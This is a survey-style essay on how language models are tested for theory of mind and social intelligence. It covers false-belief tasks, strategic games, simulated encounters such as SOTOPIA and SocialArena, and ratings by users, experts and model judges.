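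Finally, in most of these tests the answer has no consequences. *SocialEval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds them by using stories that branch according to what the test-taker does. It scores both the social abilities shown along the way and whether the character achieves a goal. The models did worse than people on both measures, and they tended to choose the kinder action even when it made them fail.

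## Theory-of-mind tests

Most questions about what somebody feels have an expected answer, so a model can answer them correctly by drawing on similar stories. Psychologists have long tested theory of mind with a task in which the expected answer can be wrong. They describe a person who holds a mistaken belief, then ask what that person will do.

### The false-belief task

*Agentic Large Language Models* gives a version of the original story, from a 1983 study by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece, puts the rest in a green cupboard and goes out. The question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

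He will look in the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know that the chocolate has moved. A child who answers from their own knowledge will point to the green one. In the original study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did.

Now suppose that the cupboards have glass doors. Maxi can see the chocolate as soon as he walks into the kitchen, so he will go to the green cupboard instead. A reader who keeps track of what Maxi can see will notice this, but a system that has learned only that people in such stories look where they left things will still answer "blue". It would also answer "blue" if Maxi's mother had phoned to tell him where she had put the chocolate.

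A second kind of false-belief task uses a misleading label. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) quotes one in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. She should believe it contains chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she should believe it contains popcorn.

### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tasks, and suggested that theory of mind had emerged in them as a by-product of learning language. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), he had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new stories, because the classic ones might have been in the models' training data. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

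*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) summarizes the dilemma posed by Kosinski's results. Either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink tests they have used for decades. Tomer Ullman rejected this choice, arguing that one can trust the tests and still doubt that a machine that passes them has theory of mind.

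Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 solved the ordinary popcorn task but still predicted that Sam would think the bag held chocolate when the bag was transparent. Shapira and colleagues then tested models on a wider range of tasks and again found failures on altered items. They named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners. They thought the models were also relying on shallow cues.

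Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. They also found that people did worse on altered false-belief items than on the originals, but still better than the models. The drop in people's performance partly contradicted critics' assumption that anyone with a theory of mind would find the alterations trivial, but the remaining gap between people and models supported the critics' main point.

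### Models of 2025 and 2026

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. These are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. On the standard stories about a moved object, the four models made one mistake in total. They made none on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings, and only occasional mistakes on sarcasm and double bluffs.

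The researchers then wrote 14 new items based on Ullman's alterations, in case his were in the models' training data. On ten of these, the four models scored between 85% and 100%. They usually answered correctly when the character had filled and labelled the box himself, or when a friend had told him what was in it. Reasoning seems to have helped, since Claude scored 100% on these ten items with reasoning on and 70% with it off.

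The other four items depended on what a character could see. Two used transparent containers, and in the other two an object ended up *on* something instead of *in* it, where anyone coming back would see it. Claude, R1 and Grok scored zero on all four. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent containers and zero on the other two. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

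De Haan and colleagues think that such items require a reader to picture the scene, which is harder for a system that works in text. They doubt that the models were just matching a familiar pattern, because that would not explain the models' success on the other altered items. But Claude's summary looks like pattern matching, because it names the type of story without mentioning whether Adu can see the flower. Both explanations could be true, since a model may reason properly about what people have been told but fall back on the familiar pattern when the clue is physical.

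A second weakness appears when the character's belief is correct. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded set of moved-object stories. The character has a false belief in some of the stories and knows where the object is in others.

| Model | False-belief items (%) | True-belief items (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
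| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

A model that always answered as if the character were mistaken would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's scores moved much closer to that pattern, but its average did not change. A benchmark with only false-belief stories would have shown a 37-point gain.

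The effect may help explain why studies disagree about whether reasoning improves theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes 2026 work by Gong and colleagues in which accuracy on three benchmarks tended to fall as models reasoned for longer, for reasons that are still unclear. Extra reasoning may help a model detect a false belief but also lead it to infer one that isn't there. This cannot be a complete explanation, because o1's scores on true-belief items rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning effort. All these models now have successors, so some of these failures may already be gone.

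### Matching answers and matching computation

Hu and colleagues, one of whom is the same Tomer Ullman, argue that the two sides in the dispute were often answering different questions. Suppose that a person sees an action *A* and infers a mental state *M*, and that a model given the same action infers *M′*. Call the computations that produce these inferences *f* and *f′*:

M = f(A)  and  M′ = f′(A)

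One can ask whether the model gives the same answers as people (*M* = *M′*), and whether it reaches them in the same way (*f* = *f′*). Some researchers use "theory of mind" to mean something stronger, that the shared computation contains a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which the observer uses to infer the cause of an action. Liu-Thompkins and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method that infers a shopper's goal in this way.

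Two systems can give the same answers through different computations. A program could multiply small numbers correctly by looking up each product in a table instead of calculating it. Hu and colleagues also use the mirror test as an example. In this test, researchers put a red mark on an animal's forehead and watch whether it touches the mark after seeing its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detected a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but that would not discredit the test for animals.

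On this account, much of the seemingly conflicting evidence is consistent. Researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly show that the models' answers match people's, while those who deny it mostly use altered test items to argue that the models reach their answers by a different computation. Both can be right about the same model. Hu and colleagues think researchers should concentrate on the computation, because nobody could list and test every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

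The best reply is that psychologists also infer human theory of mind from behaviour. Wimmer and Perner inferred it from which cupboard children pointed to. Psychologists still disagree about the computation behind it in people: some think we apply a theory, others that we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and others that we read mental states fairly directly from visible features. Since nobody has identified the human computation, nobody can yet test whether a model matches it. De Haan and colleagues follow Alan Turing and treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. For them, a model that fails on oddly worded items has a fragile skill rather than none.

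This reply works against anyone who demands direct proof of the computation, but one kind of behaviour is still not enough to show an ability. Inferring an ability from behaviour requires ruling out other ways of producing that behaviour, and a language model has more of these than a child does. A four-year-old who passes the Maxi task has not read thousands of stories like it, and adults can also watch the child tease, lie and keep secrets.

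Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, show how much behaviour can reveal about the computation behind it. They had people and models play repeated games, then worked out which of several mathematical strategies best predicted each player's choices. In the first game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Each player played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their choices.

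A player might repeat whatever has paid off, which requires no thought about the employer. A more sophisticated player estimates how often the employer inspects, and a third kind also considers how the employer will react to the player's own moves. This third strategy best fit the behaviour of both the 67 people and GPT-5, which earned about as much as they did. Simulated players using the fitted strategy closely reproduced people's behaviour but reproduced GPT-5's less well. They changed their choice in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 changed its choice in 53%.

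The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 scored above the human average against every program. It did better as the programs became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. People had only three seconds for each move. A strategy that keeps revising its estimate of the opponent's depth described people best, and a different one described GPT-5 best. This difference is uncertain, because the strategy that best described people fitted GPT-5's choices equally well before the researchers applied a penalty for complexity.

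These results are good evidence that GPT-5 takes an opponent's reasoning into account, and some evidence that it does so differently from people. But the method can only pick the best-fitting strategy from the researchers' list, and a good fit does not mean that a player predicts the opponent accurately. When the researchers made a DeepSeek model predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its best-fitting strategy changed from repeating moves that had worked to tracking the employer, even though its predictions were no better than chance.

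### Coordinating without communication

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced the familiar story with a game. (The title refers to another well-known false-belief task, in which Anne moves something while Sally is out of the room.) Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and the same four words. They cannot communicate, and they win only if they pick the same word, so they must find a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both players as the one to choose.

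In one scenario the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what each player knows.

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Stitches | The word suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for a tailor's word, so the tailor must adapt |
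| Neither | Bicycle | The word favours neither profession |

The instructions also tell each player what the other knows about them. The words stay the same in all three conditions, so a model that always picks the word with the strongest associations will fail at least some of the time.

The researchers tested 14 models on ten scenarios under these three conditions, with three different instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time when one or both players knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless the instructions told it to think about the other player's knowledge. When only one player knew the other's profession, most other models coordinated on the expected word in only 20–30% of games, compared with about 6% for two players choosing at random. When neither player knew, most models managed 10–30% with the most helpful instructions and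 almost never succeeded without them.

When only the tailor knew the other player's profession, failures came mostly from the tailor, who picked "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew what the tailor knew. Young children make the same mistake about Maxi. The surgeon's task in that condition is easier than it looks, because a surgeon who thinks only of surgery will also pick "scalpel". In other games, models correctly described what both players knew but still chose the wrong word. This illustrates the gap between literal theory of mind (predicting what others think) and functional theory of mind (acting on the prediction).

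I trust the pattern of errors more than the ranking of models. The test has only ten scenarios, and no people played it, so nobody knows how well people would score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top scorer, also wrote the scenarios and judged the quality of the models' reasoning. Whether two words match doesn't depend on a judge, but Gemini may have found its own word associations easier to follow. The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. A perceptive tailor could guess from "scalpel" that the other player is a surgeon, expect the surgeon to make the same kind of guess, and choose "stitches". Most of the failures can't be defended this way, because at least one player simply chose the word for its own profession.

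### How much of a benchmark is bookkeeping

Newer benchmarks use longer stories with more characters, and a model can fail them by misreading who moved what or losing track of where things are, before it reaches any question about beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the difficulty comes from these simpler operations by handing them to a conventional program.

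In their system, a language model first translates the story into a starting situation and a list of events, using seven permitted actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. A program then carries out the events in order. It rejects any that are impossible, such as taking something from a room the character isn't in, and records the situation after each event. Finally, the language model answers the question using this record.

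The researchers tried this with GPT-4o on three benchmarks. MMToM-QA is about one person's actions around a house, MuMa-ToM is about several people who act and talk, and FanToM consists of conversations that people join and leave.

| What GPT-4o worked from | MMToM-QA (%) | MuMa-ToM (%) | FanToM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story alone | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| A translated list of events | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
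| The list and the program's record | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| People, for comparison | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

Translating the story produced most of the improvement on two of the three benchmarks and more than half on the other, though the first FanToM score covers a slightly different mix of questions. The program's record added 5 to 11 points. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ended up above the human score on MMToM-QA and fairly close to it on MuMa-ToM. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 90.9% on MMToM-QA and 88.6% on MuMa-ToM.

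Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly penalize unreliable reading and record-keeping, not poor reasoning about beliefs. That conclusion depends on what counts as reasoning about beliefs. The program's record includes which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard. In the Maxi story, working out that Maxi did not see the chocolate move is a large part of the task, and a record that supplied this fact would leave only the last step to the model. The results show that a program can complete much of a theory-of-mind benchmark by following simple rules, but what the program does may still be part of theory of mind.

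The remaining errors are better evidence about reasoning. The researchers examined 40 wrong answers from the full system and attributed 13 to faulty records and 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct record. In one of the reasoning errors, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips, although someone who wanted chips would presumably have taken them.

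### What new and altered items rule out

Freshly written items prevent a model from repeating an answer from its training data, but their plots may still be familiar. Kosinski's 40 stories were new, and Ullman's alterations still exposed a weakness. Hu and colleagues describe another problem, which they call "training away". A company may train its model on the items that researchers have shown it to fail, so that it passes them next time without any change in its general method. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download and that stay fixed, because outsiders cannot tell how a company has updated a model it keeps private.

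Training on one kind of test can raise scores on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes ExploreToM, which automatically searches for belief-tracking stories that are hard for models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on these stories. Training on such stories improved accuracy by about 27 points. The models may have learned to track beliefs better, or they may have learned how ExploreToM builds its plots. Only a test constructed differently could distinguish the two.

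Some shortcuts work even if the model has never seen the test. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because people keep forks there. Swapping the two rooms removes this shortcut. Including stories in which the character is right shows whether a model assumes that everyone is mistaken, as o3-mini often did.

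Altered items are more informative when a model passes than when it fails. A model that passes the glass-door version of the Maxi story can't be relying on the rule that people always look where they left things. A model that fails may be unable to track beliefs, or may have missed what the glass doors imply. An item's wording can also mislead. Hu and colleagues criticize an item by Shapira and colleagues about a hard drive that contains audio files but whose label, "confusingly", reads "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests that somebody in the story will be confused, and a reader who assumes this will get the answer wrong. Researchers can check for such problems by giving the same items to people, as Strachan and colleagues did.

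The same model can also score very differently on different benchmarks. In the results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4o scored 98% on BigToM, a set of AI-generated stories about what people see, believe and do, but only 38.5% on the reworded false-belief stories. Hu and colleagues praise BigToM, among other benchmarks, for targeting the computation behind theory of mind. The gap of nearly 60 points suggests that the two tests do not measure one general ability.

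A model that passed every variant of a theory-of-mind test anyone could devise could reliably answer questions about beliefs. On the behavioural definition, it would be reasonable to call that ability theory of mind. The model might still reach its answers by a different computation from ours, and evidence from inside models is also relevant to whether it does.

Passing also would not show whether the model takes people's beliefs into account without being asked. Every false-belief task ends with a question that directs attention to what a character thinks. The woman who missed her mother's death does not ask the chatbot what she believes about the phone call, so it has to infer without prompting that she may believe she did something wrong.

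## Tests of social skill in interaction

In an interactive test, the model has to act with a partner, without being asked about the partner's beliefs or told that they matter. The partner may be a short program, another model, a character in a written scene or a live person. Researchers know the best possible response to a short program, so they can score a model's play against it exactly. A live conversation is closer to what users care about, but nobody knows how it would have gone if the model had said something else. Researchers who design these tests therefore have to trade off control and realism.

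### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they test only half of the ability. For literal theory of mind, predicting what another agent will do, the simplest measure is the percentage of the partner's moves that a player predicts correctly. For functional theory of mind, adapting one's own behaviour to that particular partner, the measure is regret: the reward that the best possible response would have earned minus the reward the player did earn, added up over all *T* rounds:

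Regret = (r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T)

Psychologists seldom distinguish between people's ability to predict what someone will do and their use of that prediction, because they assume that a person who can predict it will act on it. Riemer and colleagues found that language models often failed to use their predictions in this way.

The simplest example is rock-paper-scissors against a partner that plays rock 100 times in a row. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a perfect player chooses paper every time and finishes with 100 points. Against partners that repeat a single move, Llama 2 70B predicted the move correctly 96.8% of the time. But it scored 0.971 points per round less than a perfect player, which gives a total of about 3 over 100 rounds. If it had played the winning reply to each of its own predictions, it would have finished with about 95.

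| Player | Moves predicted correctly (%) | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had followed its own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7 | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7 | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.083 | 0.039 |

The weaker models tended to play rock, paper and scissors about equally often. Game theorists recommend this against an unknown opponent because no opponent can exploit it, but it makes little sense against one that has played rock fifty times in a row.

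The models may also have achieved their high prediction scores with little reasoning about the partner. The researchers calculated these scores from the probabilities the model assigned to the next word, and language models are very good at continuing a sequence such as "rock, rock, rock". When the researchers asked Mixtral for the same prediction in a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. But poor prediction cannot be the only problem. In another experiment, the researchers told Llama 3 70B which move the partner was about to make, and it still lost 0.238 points per round, nearly three times as much as a simple program that had to learn by trial and error.

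By contrast, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played almost perfectly but predicted badly when asked. Against partners that copied its previous move, however, it did very well in one coordination game but lost 0.906 points per round at rock-paper-scissors, close to the result of random play. All these models are now old, and the gap has probably narrowed, given GPT-5's success at the same game in the study by Sohail and colleagues.

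### Producing a belief instead of reporting one

A researcher can reverse a false-belief task by telling the model to make Maxi look for his chocolate in the wrong cupboard, instead of asking where he will look. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test built on this idea. The model receives a list of goals. For example, Olivia should be in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, but she should believe the laptop is in the break room. The model cannot talk to Olivia, so it has to bring her and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

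Harder goals combine up to three such beliefs or concern what one character thinks another believes. The researchers set 120 goals in each of five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for 600 tasks in all. Six models attempted all of them, and 40 people recruited online attempted 15 each. Each task also had a matching quiz, in which the model read a story that reached the same goal and answered questions about who believed what. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

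| | Answered every question (%) | Produced the beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| People | Not tested | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 |

The four strongest models rank in the reverse order on the quiz and in action. Their quiz scores differ only slightly, while the gaps in action are larger, and the quiz gave no reason to expect GPT-5's lead in action. GPT-5 also produced the required beliefs in 74 tasks where it failed the quiz. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may find a task easier when they have to act, because companies now train them so heavily as agents.

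People and models did better when the belief they had to produce was true. The researchers see this as a good sign for safety, since it suggests that models may be worse at deceptive tasks than at honest ones. It doesn't suggest that models are reluctant to deceive, because producing a false belief is harder for anyone. A player can give Olivia a true belief just by letting her see something, but a false one also requires hiding something from her at the right moment. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the best performer.

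The comparison with people calls for some caution. The human participants used a drag-and-drop display, because people had done unexpectedly badly on an earlier text-only version, while the models worked in text. The participants had all passed two practice tasks, but they had no particular expertise or reason to care about the outcome. The characters are also unusually easy to manage, because they go wherever the player sends them without questioning it.

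### Simulated encounters

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gave the partner its own goals. Two players share a scene, and each receives a character and a private goal. In one scene, an antique chair is on sale for $100, the buyer hopes to pay $80 and the seller wants $90. The players alternate for up to 20 turns, and on each turn they can speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave. The researchers drew 450 such tasks from 90 scenes and 40 characters.

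A judge then scores each player on seven dimensions. The last two columns of the table give results from 20 hard tasks in which GPT-4 played against people who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers | GPT-4 | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Did the player achieve the private aim? | 4.85 | 5.95 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Was the behaviour natural and in character? | 9.25 | 9.15 |
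| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did the player learn anything new and important? | 2.80 | 2.95 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Did the relationship improve or suffer? | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Money and material benefit | −5 to 5 | Did the player gain or lose? | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Did the player give any away? | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did the player break norms or laws? | 0.00 | −0.60 |

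Only the difference in goal completion was statistically significant. GPT-4 was also the judge. When models were playing, its scores correlated .71 with human raters' scores for goal completion but only .22 for keeping secrets.

The transcripts help explain why people achieved more. A GPT-4 buyer with a target of $454 sometimes opened by offering $454, so it could not end up paying less. Human buyers opened at $400 and often settled below the target. When two players disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to propose a compromise, while people held out for their own choice. *SocialEval*, which later tested models with branching stories, also found that they preferred the kinder move at the expense of the goal.

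The size of the human lead is less informative because the researchers chose these 20 tasks for being difficult for GPT-4. People would outscore GPT-4 on such tasks even if the two were equally good overall.

*SOTOPIA* remained widely used. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls it the most authoritative benchmark in the field and gives its overall score as the plain average of the seven dimensions. On the figures above, GPT-4 averages 2.59 and the people average 2.68, so the two look nearly identical even though the people were clearly better at achieving their goals.

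A player's score also depends on its partner. In one scene, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played characters who had to find out whether they had a friend in common. GPT-4 failed because Llama 2 kept ignoring its questions, even after GPT-4 pointed this out. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only if they all have the same partners.

Most of these encounters end within minutes. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) had characters meet repeatedly, so that later episodes depended on earlier ones. Models with a simple form of memory met their goals less and less well as the episodes accumulated, while people continued to do well. This is the closest simulations have come to the lasting relationships in the broader definition of artificial social intelligence.

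### SocialArena

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) aims to cover a wider range of social situations than any earlier benchmark. It defines social intelligence in language models as the ability to infer one's own and others' mental states, behave in a way that suits the situation, and stay in role. The first two parts match the two halves of Thorndike's definition. The paper adds the third because a model may drift out of character, whereas people keep a consistent character without trying.

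To cover many kinds of situation, the researchers listed six features of a social scene: whether a user is present, whether it involves two people or a group, how the people are related, whether their interests conflict, what need is at stake, and how formal the setting is. The options combine into 600 templates. A Qwen3 model turned these into scenes, using keywords from old books to avoid repeating stock plots. Automatic rules and human reviewers then removed the poor ones, leaving 5,702 scenarios.

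In one SocialArena scene, two former colleagues meet for coffee. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie is working weekends in a department that keeps losing staff. Jamie mentions answering emails at 2 a.m., and the model has to reply as Alex. The rules excluded most scenes about serious illness, suicide, severe trauma and major betrayal, so SocialArena tests tact between friends more thoroughly than responses to someone whose mother has died.

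The model first writes Alex's private thoughts, sorted under headings such as emotions, desires and beliefs, and then one to three sentences of speech or action. Human judges compare the output of two anonymous models and decide whether one is better, both are good or both are poor. They judge the thoughts and the behaviour separately and must give written reasons. At least three people judged each comparison, for 17,676 votes in all. The researchers spent $132,400 recruiting and training the judges, because human verdicts matched those of experts far more often than model verdicts did.

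All three judges chose the same label in 39% of comparisons, and two of the three did in 53%. Judges picking labels at random would have been unanimous only 6% of the time, which suggests that the judges shared a loose standard. Length complicates many comparisons of human and AI replies, but it hardly mattered here, since the winning reply was the longer one in 51% of cases.

Of the 15 models, GPT-5.1, Qwen3 Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, with similar results. All three date from November 2025 to January 2026. The smallest models scored lowest. Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to problem-solving, because some models that do equally well at coding and science scored far apart on SocialArena. A few such pairs cannot show that, and the low rank of the smallest models suggests that general ability helps. On *HEART*, the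 correlation between general ability and social skill was .70.

Wang and colleagues' main finding is that models understand social situations better than they act in them. They base this on the judges' written comments, which they grouped by topic. Six of the ten largest groups concerned behaviour, such as failing to calm a conflict or to settle the matter at hand, and most of these comments were critical. They acknowledge that the number of comments is a "dual signal", reflecting what judges pay attention to as well as what models get wrong. Judges can spot a tactless remark more easily than a mistaken inference about someone's beliefs.

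The comments on understanding were also overwhelmingly negative, which fits poorly with the claim that models understand well and only act badly. The coding scheme scored a favourable comment as 1 and anything else as 0, so a neutral remark counted against the model. The researchers could test the claim directly by counting how often models still behaved badly in replies whose reasoning the judges had found correct.

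There is better evidence that the ranking of models changes with the kind of scene. The researchers randomly split the data for each kind of scene in half. For conflict, friendship, family, romance and several others, the two halves ranked the models similarly. The rankings for different kinds of scene did not match well, so the changes are unlikely to be noise. For a company choosing a model for a tutoring service, results from scenes between teachers and pupils would be more useful than the overall leaderboard.

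Each model gives only one reply, because longer exchanges cost more to judge. This limits what the votes can show. The judges often praised or criticized a reply for its effect on the relationship, but Jamie never answers, so they had to imagine that effect.

### Real conversations and live users

*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) uses 2,221 conversations from a Chinese social networking app instead of invented scenes. Each ends with a message that is hard to answer, such as a sarcastic remark, a rejection or a test of commitment. For 312 of them, eight models and one human expert (a graduate student with a background in psychology) each wrote two replies, one directly and one after analysing the other person's motives, reasons and feelings and choosing a strategy. Three other graduate students scored everything from 0 to 10.

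The best models beat the expert at analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.04 for identifying motives, against the expert's 5.68. But the expert scored higher on direct replies, averaging 6.40 to Gemini's 5.94, and most other models were at least a point behind the expert. Analysing first did not generally improve the replies. In head-to-head comparisons, every model's direct replies won more often than the ones it wrote after analysis, and the expert's average also fell, to 6.13.

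Huang and colleagues call this a gap between thought and action, but their scoring probably widened it. An accurate but brief analysis earned 5 and a deeply insightful one earned 10, and the models wrote much longer analyses than the expert, who may have understood just as much but written less of it down. The top score for replies required taking control of the conversation, which may suit flirting on an app but would be a strange standard for comforting a friend. The study also had only one expert, so it cannot show how people in general would have done.

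If tests of theory of mind measure something useful, raising a model's score should improve its conversations. Gong, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (May 2026), using GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They tried two prompts, one telling the model to consider the user's perspective and the other telling it to anticipate the user's needs. They also tried two kinds of further training on belief-tracking stories, though only Llama received both.

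No method reliably helped in simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, moral questions, coding and editing. In simulated emotional support, the prompts raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to at most 7.58. One form of training lowered Llama's rating for ethical conduct by up to 0.40.

The researchers then had 100 people discuss a problem such as a breakup or poor sleep with several versions of one model. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies, and the conversation continued from their favourite. Participants had no consistent preference. GPT-4o's versions had average ranks between 2.43 and 2.56 out of 4, with the unmodified model at 2.53. The study was large enough to detect a modest shared preference, but not a very small one. This design also meant that no version conducted a whole conversation by itself, so the study could have missed an advantage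 that builds up over several turns.

The methods raised GPT-4o's score on one set of belief stories from 49% to 52% at most, so there was little improvement to carry over to conversation. Llama provides a better test because its gain was larger. Reinforcement learning raised its score on another set from 61% to 81%, but its support ratings hardly changed, and users ranked that version first less often than any other.

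Participants' comments suggest one reason. Belief stories train a model to track who saw what, but these users wanted the model to find out what they already knew and what kind of help they wanted. Some wanted sympathy before advice, while others found the sympathy long-winded and asked for a short list of things to do. Several complained that the models jumped to solutions without asking questions, or repeated advice they had already tried.

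Other researchers study how AI systems affect the groups they join. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a research programme that built versions of Minecraft in which an artificial social intelligence advises a team of three people with little relevant expertise. Researchers can then score what the team achieves rather than how good the advice sounds. Fiore (2025), in *Social Science and Social AI*, draws on studies of collaboration and AI coaching and reports that such systems help teamwork in some circumstances and hinder it in others. An adviser can read a team correctly and still hinder it, for instance by interrupting at a busy moment, and a test that scores only the advice would miss this.

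### Agreement and conflict with fixed-answer scores

Interactive and fixed-answer tests give similar results for weak models. The two Claude Haiku models failed nearly all of Slater and colleagues' quizzes and nearly all of their interactive tasks. For stronger models, fixed-answer tests are a poor guide to behaviour. FACET had already shown this with GPT-5, which gave strong answers but weak replies.

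In FACET, *SI-Bench* and SocialArena, part of the conflict may come from the scoring, since a reply can lose for being long, formal or not assertive enough. This does not explain the conflict in the rock-paper-scissors games or in Olivia and the laptop, because there a program determined whether the model had succeeded. These two tests are the least realistic, but they provide the firmest evidence that answering correctly and acting well are separate skills in a language model.

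Neither test can show how much the difference matters to a person seeking help. Slater and colleagues propose to approach that question by starting with a simple task and adding one complication at a time, such as characters who refuse to move or who have motives of their own. If a model then fails, researchers will know which complication caused the failure, whereas they would have to guess the cause of a failed conversation with a real user.

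## Who does the scoring: users, observers, experts and models

Scoring a reply for empathy takes judgment, whereas a program can determine who won a game of rock-paper-scissors. Researchers use four kinds of scorer, and each draws on different knowledge.

| Scorer | Draws on | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The person helped | Their own situation, including what they left unsaid, and how the reply felt | Distance from the problem, and usually other replies for comparison |
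| An outside reader | The text and everyday experience | The person's history and reaction |
| A trained expert | The text and a theory of good support | The person's history and reaction |
| A model judge | The text, the instructions in its prompt and whatever it learned in training | The person's history and reaction |

When a user writes about her mother's death, only she knows what hurts most, and an outside reader has to guess. An expert can check whether the reply named an emotion or asked a question, and a model judge can apply the same checklist to thousands of replies overnight. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* points out that recent claims of AI's superior empathy come from experiments with third-party raters, so those claims describe how replies look to people who did not need them.

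### Ratings by the people helped

The office workers in *SENSE-7* brought their own tasks and problems to one of four assistants over about four weeks. The assistants ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which have all since been replaced. After each conversation, the participants rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good" on seven dimensions, such as understanding their feelings, showing interest and remembering what they had said. They could also mark empathy as irrelevant to a reply, and did so more than half the time.

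Their judgements were highly individual. The researchers tried to predict each conversation's overall rating from the topic, the assistant, whether any reply had been poor, and the participant's age, gender, mood, personality and attitudes to AI. Together, these factors explained 29% of the variation. Knowing which participant had given the rating raised the figure to 50%, so about a fifth of the variation came from lasting differences between people that the questionnaires had missed. The other half came from differences between conversations that the analysis did not capture.

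Participants' comments suggest some of those reasons. One person typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and got advice about adopting a child. The same person marked replies down for lacking videos they had never requested. Another took a routine disclaimer about simplified examples as a sign that the assistant was considering the request from several angles. Someone reading only the transcripts would be unlikely to predict the last two reactions.

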